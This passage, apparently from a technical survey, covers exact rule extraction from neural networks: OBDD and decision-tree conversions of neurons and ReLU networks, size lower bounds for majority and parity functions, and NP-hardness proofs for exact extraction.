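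Tang and colleagues also looked for smaller diagrams. The size of an OBDD depends on the order in which it tests the inputs, and a neuron with n inputs has n! possible orders. Their method chooses the inputs one at a time, as a decision-tree program does, and merges similar nodes after each step. It guarantees a small diagram if the neuron has a large margin, meaning that its weighted sum never comes close to the threshold. For ten digit-recognition networks, the resulting circuits had 1,595 to 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for Chan and Darwiche's algorithm and 37,474 to 57,511 for the truncation method. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm used the best of 100 random orders for each neuron. But Tang and colleagues' method has to run each neuron on all 2ⁿ combinations of input values, which takes 512 runs for nine inputs and is impossible for 256.

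### Splitting the input space of a ReLU network

A ReLU is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive when it outputs 0. An activation pattern lists which units are active, and all inputs with the same pattern form a region.

Within a region, the network is linear. An active unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, and an inactive unit contributes nothing, so each layer only multiplies, adds and sets certain values to zero. For a single hidden layer with weights W₁ and biases b₁, let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The output score is then

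W₂S(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Once S is fixed, this is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The same argument works layer by layer in deeper networks.

Consider a network that raises an alarm when two thermometers differ by more than one degree. Its inputs are the readings x and y, its hidden units are ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), and it raises the alarm when their sum is greater than 1. There are four possible patterns:

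| x − y | y − x | Inputs | Sum of hidden units | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x > y | x − y | if x − y > 1 |
| inactive | active | y > x | y − x | if y − x > 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x = y | 0 | never |
| active | active | none | – | – |

The first three rows are a complete and exact set of rules. The last pattern would need x > y and y > x at the same time, so no input produces it.

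The number of regions depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of units. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer divides the plane along a straight line. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so it passes through at most k regions and cuts each of them in two. Twenty units therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions. In general, m units and d inputs give at most

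C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m units. For 20 units and ten inputs this is 616,666. With 20 or more inputs, all 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, can occur. In deeper networks, the boundaries of later units bend where they cross those of earlier ones, so the formula no longer applies, but the number of patterns never exceeds 2 to the power of the number of hidden units.

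These figures leave out regions with no width, such as the line x = y in the thermometer example. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a region in the literature. One small network in their paper has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition. They prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six, even with one hidden layer, so there is probably no fast way to do it.

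### EC-DT: regions as a decision tree

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) describes EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree), which turns the regions into a decision tree. The tree first tests whether the first hidden unit is active, which is a linear inequality in the inputs. Both branches then test the second unit, and so on. By the time a branch reaches the second layer, the first layer's activation pattern is known, so each second-layer unit is also a linear function of the inputs, and the tree can test it directly. Each leaf contains the network's linear formula for one pattern. Finally, the method discards any leaf whose path contains contradictory inequalities.

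Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 problems: an artificial one, 17 standard datasets, and two tasks in which a network steers a simulated sheepdog. All the networks had two hidden layers of five units. EC-DT's fidelity was 100% on every problem. Trees that the standard program C5 learned from the networks' answers had average fidelities between 84.6% and almost 100%.

EC-DT produced, on average, between about 10 and 282 rules per network, far fewer than the 1,024 possible patterns. For the sheepdog, it produced 232 and 282 rules, while C5 used 791 and 1,098 and was only about 93% to 94% faithful. C5 tests one variable at a time, so it approximates a sloping boundary with many small steps.

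Nguyen and colleagues converted the networks to trees, then pruned the trees with a method designed for ordinary decision trees. They measured fidelity on test data or random samples. The unpruned tree is exact by construction, but a pruned tree that matches the network on every tested input could still differ from it on others.

The rules are also hard to read. One of the datasets is for recognizing human skin from a pixel's red, green and blue values. A C5 rule classifies a pixel as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. An EC-DT rule for the same task has eleven conditions, such as −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23. Such rules are not much easier to understand than the network's weights, although they do make its behaviour in a region explicit. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the red value and drew the regions on a colour chart, but this becomes difficult with more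 than three inputs.

The main limitation is the number of units. Converting networks with 10, 20 and 30 hidden units took 1.94 seconds, 34 minutes and 24 days, respectively. Ten more units multiply the time by about 1,000, as expected when each unit doubles the number of patterns. At that rate, 40 units would take more than 60 years.

The program can explain a single decision without building the tree. It runs the network once to find which units are active, then writes down the rule for that region. This took 0.0035 seconds on average, less time than LIME took. The rule is exact throughout the region but gives no information about other regions.

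### NN2Rules: regions as a rule list

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) gives simpler conditions by restricting the inputs. It requires every feature to be a choice from a short list, such as "red" or "yellow", and divides numbers into ranges first. A region then consists of combinations of choices, so the conditions need no inequalities.

Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden ReLUs:

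| Tomato | Sum in unit 1 | Sum in unit 2 | Output sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow, small | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| yellow, medium or big | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The network adds the outputs of the two units, subtracts 1, and classifies the tomato as ripe if the result is at least 0. Both units output 0 for every yellow tomato, so the network's exact rule is "ripe if red and either medium or big".

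The algorithm finds such rules without listing every combination of feature values. For each unit in the first layer, it sets the features in a fixed order and stops once the remaining features can no longer change whether the unit is active. Gallant's expert system used the same kind of bound. The algorithm records the unit's linear formula alongside each rule. For a unit in the next layer, it combines the rules of the units that feed into it, computes the new linear formula for each combination, and splits again where necessary.

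Combining rules could take a very long time, since p units with n rules each have nᵖ combinations. The fixed order avoids most of these because two rules are compatible only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one. For example, "red" and "red, small" combine into "red, small", while "yellow" and "red, small" are incompatible. After sorting the lists, a program can find all compatible pairs in one pass. However, the fixed order often splits one natural rule into several longer ones.

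Lal and Mithal used networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four public datasets. The tasks were to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), who uses contraception (Contraception), admission to a nursery school (Nursery), and whether a car is acceptable (Cars). The full rule lists have 100% fidelity by construction. Since many of the rules are rarely or never needed, the researchers also tried keeping only those that apply to at least one training example.

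| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules with data | Fidelity, rules with data | Same, on the network's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For Adult, this removes 96% of the rules and lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point. For Nursery, it removes only 38 of 280 rules and overall fidelity is still 98.5%, but the remaining rules match barely half of the network's mistakes, while a simplified version of TREPAN matched 87.5% of them. These percentages are based on few examples, since they are consistent with only 32 mistakes for Nursery and 13 for Cars. The drop occurs because the lists contain only rules for the positive class, so deleting a rule changes the answer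 from positive to negative for every input that no other rule covers. Such inputs are unlike the training data, and networks tend to make mistakes on inputs of this kind. The full list is therefore better for finding a network's faults.

The full lists are exact, but the experiments don't show that NN2Rules can handle large problems. The biggest dataset has only 108,864 possible inputs, so simply running the network on all of them would give an exact truth table. The rule list is shorter than that table, but 12,802 rules are still too many to read.

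### Larger networks

A newer method, RENTT, also converts networks into trees with linear inequalities but handles much larger networks. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extend the theory to image networks, to recurrent networks (which process sequences such as text), and to other units that are linear in pieces. In their tests on three small classification datasets, EC-DT's running time grew roughly with the 19th power of the number of hidden units, while RENTT's grew with a power between 1.3 and 1.5. They estimate by extrapolation that RENTT could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, compared with the 96 gigabytes their own computer had.

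RENTT is faster because it builds only the branches that the training data reach. Each training example has one activation pattern, so the tree can't have more leaves than examples. The Iris dataset has 150 examples, so its tree has at most 150 leaves, however large the network is.

In the regions that contain training data, the tree matches the network on every input, including untested ones. Monke and colleagues describe the tree as exactly equivalent to the network, but this is true only in those regions. An input with a new pattern has no branch, and the user has to go back to the network to add one. Users can explain decisions on familiar inputs with the tree, but they can't use it to show that the network never approves a certain kind of applicant, because one of the missing regions could contain such an approval.

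A complete tree has to include every region. Stargalla and colleagues list more than a dozen programs that count or enumerate regions, including some from 2026. Several start in one region and move to its neighbours, which avoids the impossible patterns that EC-DT has to build and then discard. But a program that writes a separate rule for every region needs at least as many steps as there are regions. The largest network for which Nguyen and colleagues timed a complete conversion had only 30 hidden units.

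## How large exact rules must be

EC-DT took 24 days to convert a network with 30 hidden units. A better algorithm or a faster computer could shorten that time, but neither helps if the shortest exact description is too long to write down. A proof that every exact description in some language is long holds however much computing time is available, even if P equals NP.

There are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n inputs but only 2^s descriptions with s bits, so most functions need descriptions of about 2ⁿ bits in any language. We can't conclude much about networks from this, because a list of weights is also a description, so most functions have no small network either. The interesting functions have a small network but no short description in some rule language.

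### Majority

Suppose a committee of 21 members passes a proposal if at least 11 vote yes. A threshold neuron computes this function with 21 weights of 1 and a threshold of 11, and one M-of-N rule, 11-of-21, describes it exactly. The loan neuron computes the three-input version, with C negated.

The shortest DNF for the committee has 352,716 conjunctions. Any conjunction that guarantees a pass must require at least 11 yes votes, because otherwise all the other members could vote no and the proposal would fail. When exactly 11 members vote yes, some conjunction in the DNF must be true. It can require yes votes only from those 11 members, so it must require all of them. Each group of 11 therefore needs its own conjunction, and there are C(21, 11) = 352,716 such groups.

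A decision tree is no shorter, because each path to output 1 is a conjunction that guarantees a pass. The tree therefore has at least 352,716 leaves for passing and, by symmetry, at least 352,716 for failing.

An OBDD avoids this growth because it can merge all paths with the same number of yes votes so far. It needs one test for each combination of 0 to 10 yes votes and 0 to 10 no votes, since the 11th vote on either side decides the result. That makes 11 × 11 = 121 tests. For any odd number of inputs n, the diagram has ((n + 1)/2)² tests, so it grows only quadratically. With three inputs, it has four tests, the same as the loan neuron's diagram.

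### Parity

The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. It describes a hallway light with n switches, each of which toggles the light.

A small network with n hidden neurons can compute the parity of n inputs. Each hidden neuron adds up the inputs with weights of 1, and the neurons' thresholds run from 1 to n. If s inputs are 1, the first s hidden neurons output 1 and the rest output 0. The output neuron gives them alternating weights of 1 and −1, so its sum is 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even, and its threshold is 1. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses almost the same design, with one extra hidden neuron whose output never changes.

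In a DNF for parity, every conjunction must mention all n inputs. If it left one out, changing that input would change the parity while the conjunction stayed true. Each conjunction therefore covers a single combination of inputs, so the DNF needs 2^(n−1) conjunctions, one for each combination with an odd number of 1s. For the same reason, every path in a decision tree must test all n inputs, which gives 2ⁿ leaves. An OBDD only tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so it needs one node for the first input and two for each later one, or 2n − 1 nodes.

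Parity also has a short rule list if the conditions can be M-of-N. For 21 inputs, the list begins: "If all 21 are 1, output 1. Otherwise, if at least 20 are 1, output 0. Otherwise, if at least 19 are 1, output 1." It continues this way down to "at least 1".

| Language | Majority of 21 | Parity of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Network of threshold neurons | 1 neuron | 22 neurons |
| List of M-of-N rules | 1 rule | 21 rules |
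| OBDD | 121 tests | 41 tests |
| DNF | 352,716 conjunctions | 1,048,576 conjunctions |
| Decision tree | 705,432 leaves | 2,097,152 leaves |

The last three rows give the smallest possible sizes. The first two give the sizes of the versions described above.

### Functions with no small OBDD

*On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, 1994) uses a single neuron to show how much the order of the tests can affect the size of an OBDD. In a version with 20 inputs, there are two groups of ten, and the weights in each group are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. The threshold is 1,023, half the total weight.

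If the diagram tests all of the first group before the second, the sum after ten tests can be any whole number from 0 to 1,023. Each sum needs its own node. For each one, some setting of the second group brings the total to exactly 1,023, so the neuron outputs 1. With the same setting and any smaller sum, it outputs 0. The diagram therefore needs 1,024 nodes at this level. If the diagram instead tests inputs of equal weight one after the other, the number of nodes per level stays below a fixed constant, however many inputs there are.

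Hosaka and colleagues then constructed a neuron for which every order is bad. Its inputs form a grid with k rows and k columns, where k is even, and the input in row i and column j has the weight

2^(i−1) + 2^(j+k−1).

Each weight has two 1s in binary, one marking the row and one marking the column. The threshold is half the total weight. They prove that under every variable order, some level of the OBDD has at least 2^(k/2) nodes, which is 2^(√n/2) for n = k² inputs.

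*A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) gives a clearer proof. Whatever order the inputs are tested in, there is a first point at which the tested inputs come from k/2 different rows or k/2 different columns. If the rows reach k/2 first, we can pick one tested input from each of these rows and set the other tested inputs to 0. The picked inputs have their row digits in different places, so each of the 2^(k/2) ways of setting them gives a different sum.

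As in the smaller example, these sums need separate nodes if each can be completed to a total that equals the threshold. We can rearrange the rows and columns so that all the tested inputs fit into one quarter of the grid. We then set the untested inputs in that quarter to 0, copy the quarter to the diagonally opposite one, and fill the other two with the same pattern but with zeros and ones swapped. Every row and column then contains k/2 ones, so the completed sum is exactly half the total weight.

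This proof makes no assumption about complexity classes. Abío and colleagues also have a much shorter proof that some neurons have no polynomial-size OBDD, but it assumes that NP and coNP are different.

The lower bound is weak for small grids. For a 16 × 16 grid, which has as many inputs as Shi and colleagues' digit images, it is only 256 nodes. For a 100 × 100 grid it is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, but some of the weights then need 200 binary digits, and the standard 64-bit floating-point format holds 53. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that individual neurons in real networks have huge diagrams. The O(nW) bound rules out huge diagrams for neurons with small integer weights. Even very large weights don't always require huge diagrams, since Abío and colleagues prove that an OBDD of polynomial size exists whenever all the weights are powers of two.

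The worst case for a single neuron is probably higher than 2^(√n/2). *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions* (Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima, 1996) raised the lower bound to Ω(n · 2^(c·n^(1−ε))) for constants c and ε, which is closer to the upper bound of about 2^(n/2) when ε is small.

A network with several neurons can have an exponentially large OBDD even when its weights are small. One example computes the hidden weighted bit function, which counts how many of its n inputs are 1 and, if there are s of them, outputs the value of input s (or 0 if s is 0). The network uses the counting neurons from the parity network. For each j, another neuron checks that exactly j inputs are 1 and that input j is 1, and the output neuron outputs 1 if any of these checking neurons does. If the checking neurons can receive the inputs directly, this takes 2n + 1 neurons, with all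 weights equal to 1 or −1. According to *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016), the function's OBDD has size 2^Ω(n), meaning at least 2^(cn) for some positive constant c once n is large.

An SDD, whose nodes can branch on statements about several variables, can represent this function much more compactly. The paper divides the function into 2n mutually exclusive cases, each with an OBDD of size O(n²) under any variable order. A single SDD node can combine all these cases, so the whole diagram has polynomial size.

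Some neurons have no small SDD, though. In *A lower bound on DNNF encodings of pseudo-Boolean constraints*, De Colnet keeps the weights of the k × k grid but changes the threshold to 2^(2k) − 1, and proves that every DNNF for this neuron has size 2^Ω(k). A DNNF is a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which the two sides of an "and" never share a variable. The proof uses the k! inputs with exactly one 1 in every row and column, all of which reach the threshold exactly. A DNNF with s gates must cover these inputs with at most s blocks, each combining independent choices for two separate sets of variables. Each block contains only an exponentially small fraction of the k! inputs.

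This result also applies to DNFs, decision trees, OBDDs and SDDs, because they all convert easily into DNNFs of similar size. It covers unordered sets of M-of-N rules too, because each rule has an OBDD of at most quadratic size, and joining these OBDDs with "or" gives a DNNF. De Colnet's neuron therefore has no short exact description in any of these languages, although a single linear inequality defines it.

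### Naming the language

Whether a network is too complex for rules therefore depends on the language the rules are written in. Researchers compare languages by their succinctness. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) calls a language L₁ at least as succinct as L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every description of size m in L₂ has an equivalent in L₁ of size at most p(m).

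By this definition, DNF is not at least as succinct as OBDDs, because parity has small OBDDs but only exponentially large DNFs. OBDDs are not at least as succinct as DNF either, because some short DNFs have only exponentially large OBDDs, whatever the variable order. If an extraction program runs out of memory while writing a DNF, the network may still have a small OBDD.

Even within one rule language, the size of an exact rule set can depend on which class the rules describe. Suppose a lender looks for 25 warning signs in five groups of five, and refuses anyone who shows all five signs in any group. Five conjunctions describe the refusals. A conjunction for approvals must name one missing sign from each group, which can be done in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) proves that no shorter DNF exists for functions of this kind. An auditor who sees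 only the approval rules might conclude that the lender's policy is very complicated.

### Size and readability

These counts are arguably a poor measure of readability. The committee's 352,716 conjunctions follow an obvious pattern, and a member who asks why a proposal passed needs to see only one of them. Parity has a diagram with only 41 tests, but anyone using it has to check all 21 inputs.

Cooper and colleagues therefore measure the length of the explanation for each decision instead of the size of the whole description. An explanation is a minimal set of facts about an input that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. They ask whether every decision, positive or negative, has an explanation with at most k facts. For the committee, the smallest such k is 11, because any 11 votes on the winning side are enough. For parity of 21 inputs, it is 21, even though parity has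 the smaller OBDD.

The ranking changes again if the user asks what would reverse a decision. Changing any one input reverses parity, whereas reversing a unanimous committee takes 11 changes. Cooper and colleagues prove that if k facts are always enough to explain a decision, then k changes are always enough to reverse it, because the user can take any input with the opposite decision and copy the facts that guarantee that decision. The converse is false for parity, since one change reverses a decision but explaining it requires every input.

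Their measure also depends partly on the choice of language. It requires an explanation to list individual facts, so the explanation of the committee's decision has length 11. Most people would accept the M-of-N condition "more than half voted yes" as an explanation.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has an explanation with at most k facts, the function has a DNF with at most kᵏ conjunctions, regardless of the number of inputs. The proof starts with the explanations for approval and one explanation for refusal. Each approval explanation must contradict at least one fact in the refusal explanation, since otherwise some applicant would satisfy both. The refusal explanation has at most k facts, so at least 1/k of the approval explanations contradict the same fact and therefore share a condition.

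We can repeat the argument on only those explanations, using a refusal explanation compatible with the conditions they share. If no such refusal explanation exists, the shared conditions guarantee approval, and only one explanation can remain because explanations are minimal. Otherwise, each round keeps at least one in k of the explanations and adds a shared condition. After k rounds, the remaining explanations share k conditions, which is the most they can have, so they are identical. There were therefore at most kᵏ explanations at the start.

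For k = 4 the limit is 256 conjunctions. If a network's shortest DNF has more than 256, at least one of its decisions has no explanation with four facts or fewer. A lower bound on size can therefore be evidence that some decisions are hard to explain. For larger k the limit is too high to be of much use: for k = 11 it is about 285 billion, far above the committee's 352,716 conjunctions.

Cooper and colleagues also designed the nested k-DNF, a type of model that guarantees short explanations, and trained it on 11 datasets. Overall, it was about as accurate as decision trees at most k tests deep, but the results varied by dataset. With k = 5 on a diabetes dataset, the DNFs had an average of 5.0 conjunctions and 79.7% accuracy, while the trees had 27.4 leaves and 77.6% accuracy. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, the DNFs had 10.6 conjunctions and the trees 22.4 leaves, but the DNFs were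 only 75.5% accurate, compared with 91.0% for the trees. The size comparison is biased towards the DNFs, because they list rules for only one class, while a tree has leaves for both. The experiments didn't test whether people understood the DNFs better.

Nested k-DNFs, like the readable models that Rudin recommends, are learned directly from data and don't explain an existing network. For an existing network, the function it computes determines how many facts each explanation needs, and no extraction method can use fewer without losing perfect fidelity.

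## Why exact extraction is NP-hard

Some networks have no short exact description in a given rule language, so no program can write out an exact description of them quickly. Many networks do have a short exact description, but finding it whenever it exists, which would be enough for most auditors, is still NP-hard.

Mostefa Golea published complexity results on rule extraction in 1996. As Zhou summarizes them, extracting rules from a trained network and learning rules directly from data are both NP-hard in many cases. For someone who only wants good rules, training a network first may therefore not avoid the computational difficulty. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998), which Golea co-wrote, still called for a consistent theoretical basis for the field. A short proof now shows that exact extraction is NP-hard.

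### From a formula to a network

The proof uses 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which a formula is an "and" of clauses, and each clause joins at most three variables or negated variables with "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete. The argument has four steps:

1. A program can quickly turn any 3-SAT formula into a network that outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula.
2. An exact extractor turns this network into an OBDD with the same output on every input.
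3. A program can quickly tell from an OBDD whether any input gives output 1.
4. If the extractor were fast, these steps together would be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and P would equal NP.

For step 1, the network has one hidden neuron per clause. The neuron gives each plain variable a weight of 1 and each negated variable a weight of −1, and its threshold is 1 minus the number of negated variables. The unsatisfiable formula from the background section has five clauses:

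| Clause | Neuron |
|---|---|
| ¬A ∨ ¬B | −A − B ≥ −1 |
| ¬A ∨ C | −A + C ≥ 0 |
| ¬B ∨ C | −B + C ≥ 0 |
| A ∨ B | A + B ≥ 1 |
| ¬C | −C ≥ 0 |

The second neuron, for example, outputs 0 only when A is 1 and C is 0, the one case where its clause is false. The output neuron gives every hidden neuron a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 5, so it outputs 1 only if all five clauses are true. No input makes them all true, so the network always outputs 0.

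Step 3 works because a path through an OBDD tests each variable at most once. A path therefore can't require a variable to be both 0 and 1, so each path has an input that follows it. This means the network outputs 1 for some input exactly when the diagram has a path from its first node to output 1, and a program can search for such a path by visiting each node once.

The networks in this proof have one hidden layer, weights of 1 or −1, and at most three inputs per hidden neuron. Compiling each neuron separately is easy, since a clause neuron needs at most three tests and the output neuron needs one per clause. The difficulty comes entirely from joining the diagrams, which was also the bottleneck in Shi and colleagues' method. Exact extraction is therefore NP-hard even for networks with small weights and few connections per hidden neuron. The extractor also has full access to the weights,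 so the hardness does not come from a lack of information.

### When the shortest description is tiny

One could object that this theorem only restates the problem of size. A small network can compute the hidden weighted bit function, but every OBDD for it is exponentially large, and a program needs at least one step for every node it writes. So no extractor can run in time polynomial in the size of the network alone, whether or not P equals NP. A fairer standard would allow more time for longer answers by requiring time polynomial in both the size of the network and the size of its smallest OBDD.

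The problem is still NP-hard under this more generous rule, because an unsatisfiable formula has the smallest diagram possible. Its network always outputs 0, so the diagram is a single node labelled 0.

Suppose an extractor takes at most p(s, t) steps, where s is the size of the network, t is the number of nodes in its smallest OBDD, and p is a known polynomial. To test whether a formula is satisfiable, we build its network and run the extractor for at most p(s, 1) steps. If it finishes, we look for a path to output 1 in its diagram. If it doesn't, the smallest diagram must have more than one node, so the network sometimes outputs 1 and the formula is satisfiable. Both cases give the right answer in polynomial time, so such an extractor could exist only if P equals NP.

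A similar construction shows that it is NP-hard even to estimate the diagram's size. We take a formula's network, place a network for the hidden weighted bit function next to it with separate inputs, and add a neuron that outputs 1 only if both networks do. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the combined network always outputs 0 and its diagram has one node. If the formula is satisfiable, fixing its variables at satisfying values leaves the hidden weighted bit function, whose OBDD has exponentially many nodes. Fixing variables never makes an OBDD larger, so the combined network's diagram must also be exponentially large. A fast program that distinguished these two cases would solve 3-SAT. An auditor therefore has no fast, generally reliable way to tell whether exact extraction is worth attempting.

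Networks that always give the same output are unusual, but short rules can also be hard to find for other networks. Let N be the product of two different primes. Multiplying two binary numbers takes only simple logical steps, so a network of modest size can read two numbers greater than 1 and output 1 only if their product is N. For N = 15, it outputs 1 only for (3, 5) and (5, 3). Exactly two inputs give output 1 for any such N, so an OBDD needs at most two nodes per input variable. The primes can be read from this diagram, so finding it is at least as hard as factoring N.

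An extractor that ran in time polynomial in the size of the network and its smallest diagram could therefore factor large numbers, and much of today's encryption depends on that being infeasible. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, so the example doesn't replace the proof, but it gives specific networks whose exact rules are short and, as far as is publicly known, infeasible to extract. Basu and Sabin reported on 28 November 2026 that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

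### Rule languages that avoid the problem

Step 3 of the proof depends on the rule language. The same networks have short exact rule lists that a program can write down in linear time. Each clause becomes a rule that describes how the clause fails, and a default rule comes last. For the five-clause formula, the list is:

1. If A and B, output 0.
2. Otherwise, if A and not C, output 0.
3. Otherwise, if B and not C, output 0.
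4. Otherwise, if neither A nor B, output 0.
5. Otherwise, if C, output 0.
6. Otherwise, output 1.

This list has perfect fidelity, and anyone can apply it to a given input. But no input reaches line 6, and a reader can't see this without solving the satisfiability problem. If the list had 300 variables and 1,000 rules, a regulator could use it to check the decision on any single applicant without ever finding out whether the network approves anyone.

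A program can turn any network of threshold neurons into an exact circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates in polynomial time by writing out the binary arithmetic that each neuron performs. Exact extraction is therefore hard only for rule languages in which certain questions are easy to answer.

| Language | Does any input give 1? | Does every input give 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, OBDD or SDD | polynomial | polynomial |
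| DNF or DNNF | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Rule list | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Circuit | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

The proof applies to every language marked "polynomial" in the middle column. Shi and colleagues point out that on a DNNF, the most general of these, a program can answer the question in linear time. The proof doesn't apply to rule lists, but this doesn't mean that every small network has a short rule list.

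The difficulty of extracting a DNF also seems to depend on which class the rules describe. Lines 1 to 5 of the list above are a complete DNF for output 0, which a program can write immediately, but finding the DNF for output 1 is NP-hard. An extractor could try choosing the easier class each time.

This strategy fails if we add one input, z, and build a network that outputs the formula's value when z is 1 and the opposite value when z is 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is 1 exactly when z is 0, so each class has a DNF with a single condition. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives output 1 when z is 1 and output 0 when z is 0. The rules for output 1 must therefore include one that allows z = 1, and the rules for output 0 must include one that allows z = 0, so we can tell from either set whether the formula is satisfiable.

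We could call a description understandable only if a program can quickly determine from it whether each output ever occurs. Under this definition, extracting an exact, understandable description is NP-hard by the proof above. The definition suits the regulator, who asks about all applicants. It fits ordinary usage less well, since it admits an OBDD with a million nodes but excludes some rule lists that a loan officer could easily follow.

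### Networks with ReLUs

We can adapt the proof to ReLU networks whose inputs are any numbers between 0 and 1. For each clause, one ReLU computes a shortfall, which is 1 minus the sum of the clause's terms, or 0 if that is negative. A negated variable ¬x counts as 1 − x. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the shortfall is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

Fractional inputs can leave every clause without a shortfall even if the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, if every input is 1/2, each clause with three terms adds up to 1.5. The network therefore adds a penalty for each input equal to its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. With ReLUs, this distance is x − ReLU(2x − 1). For x = 0.3 it is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and for x = 0.9 it is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

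The network outputs 1 if the shortfalls and penalties add up to at most 1/4. A satisfying assignment has a total of 0, so the network outputs 1. Conversely, suppose the network outputs 1 on some input, and we round each of the input's values to 0 or 1. Before rounding, each clause's sum is at least 1 minus its shortfall. Rounding lowers the sum by at most the total penalty, so it is still at least 3/4. The rounded sum is a whole number, so it must be at least 1, and the rounded input satisfies the formula.

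The proof also covers EC-DT's decision trees, which test linear inequalities. A program can use linear programming to check in polynomial time whether the inequalities along a path contradict each other. Checking every leaf this way shows whether any input gives output 1, so a fast exact extractor for such trees would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the smallest tree is again a single leaf, and the argument about stopping the extractor early still applies. An algorithm that avoided building most of EC-DT's regions would therefore still have to solve an NP-hard problem, even for networks whose smallest tree is tiny.

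### A single neuron

Exact extraction is NP-hard even for a single neuron if its weights can have many digits. The proof uses subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some subset of a given list of positive whole numbers adds up to exactly a target T.

We use the numbers as the weights of two neurons, one with threshold T and one with threshold T + 1. The first outputs 1 for every subset whose sum is at least T, and the second for every subset whose sum is at least T + 1. The difference between the two counts is the number of subsets that add up to exactly T. A program can count the inputs that produce a 1 in a single pass through an OBDD, so a fast way to compile neurons into OBDDs would let us solve the subset-sum problem quickly.

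Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have 16 subsets:

| Target T | Inputs with sum ≥ T | Inputs with sum ≥ T + 1 | Subsets with sum T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 6 | 1 (5 + 7) |
| 17 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives a similar proof for naive Bayes classifiers. Shi and colleagues rely on this proof when they state that compiling a neuron is NP-hard. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the prior odds of a class by a factor for each feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as a neuron does.

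Their proof uses only one diagram. It starts from another NP-complete problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Each feature adds its number to a sum if it is true and subtracts it if it is false, so flipping every feature changes the sign of the sum. If no equal split exists, the sum is never 0, so it is positive for exactly half of all inputs. If an equal split exists, some sums are 0 and fewer than half are positive.

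For instance, the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 split equally because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6, and only 7 of their 16 signed sums are positive. Replacing the 8 with a 7 leaves no equal split, and 8 of the 16 sums are positive.

Comparing classifiers is hard for the same reason. The neurons with thresholds T and T + 1 are equivalent exactly when no subset of the weights adds up to T, so testing two neurons for equivalence directly from their weights is coNP-complete. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, recommend decision diagrams partly because the diagrams make this test efficient for naive Bayes classifiers.

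For single neurons, however, the objection about size is largely correct. If the order of the inputs is fixed, a program can work out, for each node it creates, the full range of running sums for which the rest of the diagram would be the same. It can then reuse that node for any other path whose sum is in that range.

The program therefore expands each node only once, and its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the finished diagram. So for a given order, a neuron with a small diagram is easy to compile. If P ≠ NP, the hard subset-sum problems must correspond to neurons with very large diagrams.

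For single neurons, NP-hardness therefore adds little to the size bounds. The OBDD for Hosaka and colleagues' neuron is exponentially large in every variable order, so polynomial-time compilation is impossible in general, even if P = NP. When the weights are small whole numbers, the O(nW) algorithm compiles a neuron quickly. Compiling a network can still be hard even if its weights are small or its diagram is small.

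### Finding the smallest description

Many extraction methods aim for the smallest exact description, not just any exact one. This can add a second difficulty, because the program has to search through possible descriptions as well as guarantee agreement with the network. Looking at models other than neural networks helps separate the two difficulties.

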